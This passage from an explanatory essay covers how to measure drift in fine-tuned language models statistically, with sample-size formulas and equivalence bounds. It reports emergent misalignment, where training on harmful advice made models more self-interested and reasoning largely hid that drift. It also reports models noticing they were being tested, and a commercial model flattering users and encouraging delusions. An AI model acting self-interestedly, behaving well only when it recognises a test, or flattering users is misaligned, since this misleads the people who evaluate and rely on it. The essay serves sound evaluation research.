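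A style test could use the same approach. A developer who suspects that refusal training makes cooking answers more cautious could train copies of the model on the same number of examples, with refusals making up 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of them. If hedging in the cooking answers rose steadily with the share of refusals, the refusals would be a likely cause. If it rose equally in every copy, fine-tuning in general would be the more likely cause.

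### How much an unchanged model varies

For the null test, every model answered every question twice under the same settings. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 points, but positive and negative differences partly cancelled, leaving an average of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

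A null test run in one session can miss other sources of noise. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its score varied by up to about 3 points. A developer should therefore run both versions of a model on the same server. Repeating the training with a different random seed gave results that agreed within their intervals.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) takes a similar approach to ordinary writing, running each prompt 20 or 30 times on an unchanged model. Some of the prompts were about style. Repeating prompts in this way would show how much a hedge count varies by chance.

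Six paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than six separate questions, because a model that answers one badly will probably answer the others badly too. Kaplan therefore calculated the intervals by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. The correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more extreme example from a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, and so increased the variance about ninefold.

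Kaplan also separated the judge's noise from the model's. When the judge relabelled 600 answers, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge's inconsistency accounted for 2–16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73–96%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge.

A program that counts words has no noise of this kind, because it always gives the same count for the same text. It can still make consistent errors, such as counting the "may" of permission as a hedge. An error that affects both versions equally cancels out in the comparison. But if training makes the model give permission more often, the program will report a rise in hedging that didn't happen.

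### The smallest detectable change

The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is about 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. Qwen's figure was lower with reasoning on because it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little. There were too few harmful requests to reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

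When a comparison found no drift, Kaplan reported an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, the bound is 2.9 points either way. One comparison with an interval of −9.2 to +0.3 also found no significant change, but the model could have become 9 points less aligned without the test detecting it.

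These calculations cast doubt on many published rates of emergent misalignment. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Many studies ask only eight different questions, and repeating them thousands of times does not show how the model would answer other questions.

### Drift that reasoning concealed

The next table gives the change in self-interest scores relative to the 0% copy, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers. The last column gives how far Qwen's activations moved along a "power-seeking" direction, as a percentage of the movement at the full dose.

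| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, the 95% interval for the change was −3.2 to +1.4 points. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a drop of 30.4 points (interval −39.7 to −21.2). The same model also gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

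The internal readings changed with the dose, much as behaviour did when reasoning was off. But training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model more self-interested. A developer who saw only the internal reading, and had no copy trained on correct advice for comparison, could have raised a false alarm.

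A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, although Kaplan cut the reasoning off before it finished in 87% of those answers. Meaningless filler also seemed to reduce the drop. With 256 tokens of repeated dots, or of the sentence "Let me think about this carefully before answering", the drop was about 15 points, compared with 23 with nothing and 5 with real reasoning. This result is uncertain, because filler differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons. An earlier attempt used a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto as filler, but most of the answers were then about the trip.

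The model does not seem to have planned misconduct in its reasoning and then hidden it in its answers. At the 75% dose, misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning, or that reasoning brings its original safety training back into effect. Reasoning also raises every version's score towards 100%, which leaves less room for differences between versions, but this could not account for a 30-point gap.

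Kaplan advises testing reasoning models with reasoning both on and off, since many companies shorten it or switch it off to save money. The same advice should apply to style tests. No one seems to have checked whether the wording of Qwen's answers changed at the doses where its behavior appeared normal.

The study did record one measure close to style, which was how often Qwen used up its 8,000-token limit before answering. The unmodified model almost never did. The copy trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and the copy trained on harmful advice on 40%. This measure clearly separated the fine-tuned copies from the unmodified model, but it barely distinguished harmful training from harmless training.

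### Whether the models recognised the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make any test of behaviour unreliable. Kaplan's questions were easy to recognise as test questions, and two LLM judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test instead of a real user. But across the 30 self-interest questions, answers to the ones that looked most like tests did not drift less than answers to the others.

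Kaplan also counted how often the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. The unmodified Qwen and the copies trained on medical advice did so on 11–15% of questions. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical answers in the prompt, presented as the unmodified model's own, the rate reached 75%, but the answers caused no detectable drift. These checks are reassuring about accidental drift, but they do not cover a model that deliberately hides its drift.

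A style test may have an advantage here because it can use ordinary requests. A model is unlikely to treat a question about bread as a test of its character. The developer could draw the questions from real conversations, which Kaplan did not have.

### How many answers a style test needs

Suppose the old version of a model hedges in 20% of its answers, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24%, at the 5% significance level. If every answer is independent, the number needed from each version is

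n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.24, the formula gives about 1,700 answers per version. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 per version.

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts tend to make any model hedge. A question about whether leftover rice is safe to eat probably does, while a request to convert cups to grams does not. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the two versions on each prompt. Suppose both versions hedge on 13.3% of prompts, only the old one on 6.7%, and only the new one on 10.7%. The old version still hedges on 20% of prompts and the new one on 24%, but the correlation between them is now 0.5, so about 840 prompts are enough.

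Those prompts need to differ in more than wording. If the developer wrote 140 questions and paraphrased each one six times, and the correlation between paraphrases tripled the variance, the test would need about 2,500 prompts.

Collecting several answers to each prompt also helps, up to a point. Miller's general formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect and K is the number of answers per prompt. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each version's answers to the same prompt vary, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the contribution of the σ² terms. If ω² is 0.03 and the two σ² terms add up to about 0.14, four answers per prompt would cut the number of prompts from 840 to about 320, but raise the number of answers from each version to nearly 1,300. This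 is worthwhile only if good prompts are harder to get than answers.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks its most probable token. If training raised the probability of "may" from 20% to 24% at some point in an answer, and "will" remained more probable, the model would write "will" before and after training, and the change would not appear in the text.

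An equivalence bound is just as useful for style. Suppose the developer tests 840 prompts and hedging rises from 20% to 20.5%. The 90% interval for the change would run from about −1.8 to +2.8 points. The developer could report that hedging probably changed by less than 3 points, which is more informative than reporting no significant change.

### Testing fifty features at once

A developer who does not know what to look for might measure fifty features, such as hedges, lists, dashes and apologies. Testing each feature at the 0.1% level would limit false alarms across so many tests, but detecting the same rise in hedging would then take about 3,700 independent answers per version, or 1,800 paired prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can calculate sample sizes and apply less strict corrections, including the false discovery control used in model diffing.

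Combining all the features into one score avoids the correction for multiple comparisons but can hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of conduct on the copy of Qwen trained only on harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Likewise, averaging over fifty features could hide a jump in apologies.

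Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions and measured the change again, getting the 12 points in the table. The effect shrank, just as the gap between Hamilton and Madison shrank when Mosteller and Wallace tested their chosen words on new papers. To confirm three of the fifty stylistic features in the same way, a developer would need about 1,100 new prompts.

### Tracking models after release

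Outside researchers who track commercial models have much less control than Kaplan, who could train every version and keep the settings fixed. An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the two versions. Asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance could not explain most of the difference.

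They also recorded the length of GPT-4's answers, which fell on two tasks for different reasons. When GPT-4 had to decide whether numbers were prime, its average answer fell from 638 characters to 4 because it had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. On sensitive questions, its average answer fell from over 600 characters to about 140 because it refused more often and explained its refusals less. An auditor who saw only that the answers had become much shorter could not have known why.

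A change in formatting can also look like a loss of ability. The June version of GPT-4 put extra quotation marks around its code, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10%. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* later found larger changes in behaviour under a single model name. It tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August and October 2025, using 14 conversations about subjects such as conspiracies and delusions. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery and encouraging delusions were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a change in the testing method is an unlikely explanation. Kaplan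 points out, however, that neither this study nor the one from 2023 states the smallest change it could have detected.

Companies' documents rarely show whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through APIs. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one the company had tested for safety. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" had stayed the same since May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions.

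Automated monitors can at least detect that something has changed. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests at regular intervals and compared the answers with an earlier set. In controlled trials, their monitor detected a new model version or lower numerical precision at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. One alarm about a commercial service came from a hardware switch after a machine failed.

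Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring much cheaper by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable answer, so that a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. Using five such prompts with three answers each, they checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public records showed that it had switched to a different model. An outside auditor could run a monitor like this all the time and start the more expensive tests of style and conduct only after an alarm.

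### Comparing style with character across many models

No published study seems to have measured both the style and the character of many fine-tuned models to see whether the two change together. Nghiem and colleagues came closest, but their style directions measured style in activations rather than text. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) could supply the style half of such a study. It measured 24 stylistic features in 13 models and found that an average of 19.9 differed from the baseline by more than 10%. All the models overused "However" at the start of sentences.

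*DataShield* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless examples that it had rated as posing a high or low risk to safety. Training on the low-risk examples barely changed the models' token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. But the test prompts were harmful requests, where a change in token probabilities may only reflect a change in how often the model refuses. The result is therefore weak evidence about the style of answers to cooking questions.

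*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) divided training examples by several linguistic features and trained models on each part. The features changed the rate of misalignment by only 1–2%, while the difference between the harmful examples and the controls was about 30–40%. This suggests that the misalignment came from the examples' meaning rather than their style. The experiment did not test whether the trained models' own style had changed.

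To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a style measure and a character measure, a study would need about 29 independently trained models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85. Kaplan trained 22 versions, which is too few, and they are too similar because 18 of them were trained on medical advice.

Kaplan's data include every answer, and researchers can request the text of most of them. As an easy first test, they could count the hedges in those answers and check whether the counts change with the dose, with reasoning on and off. A correlation would be weak evidence, because the copies may have picked up more of the harmful answers' phrasing as the dose rose. A stronger test would include refusal training, unlearning and changes of tone, and check whether a style measure chosen on some kinds of training predicts changes in conduct after the others.
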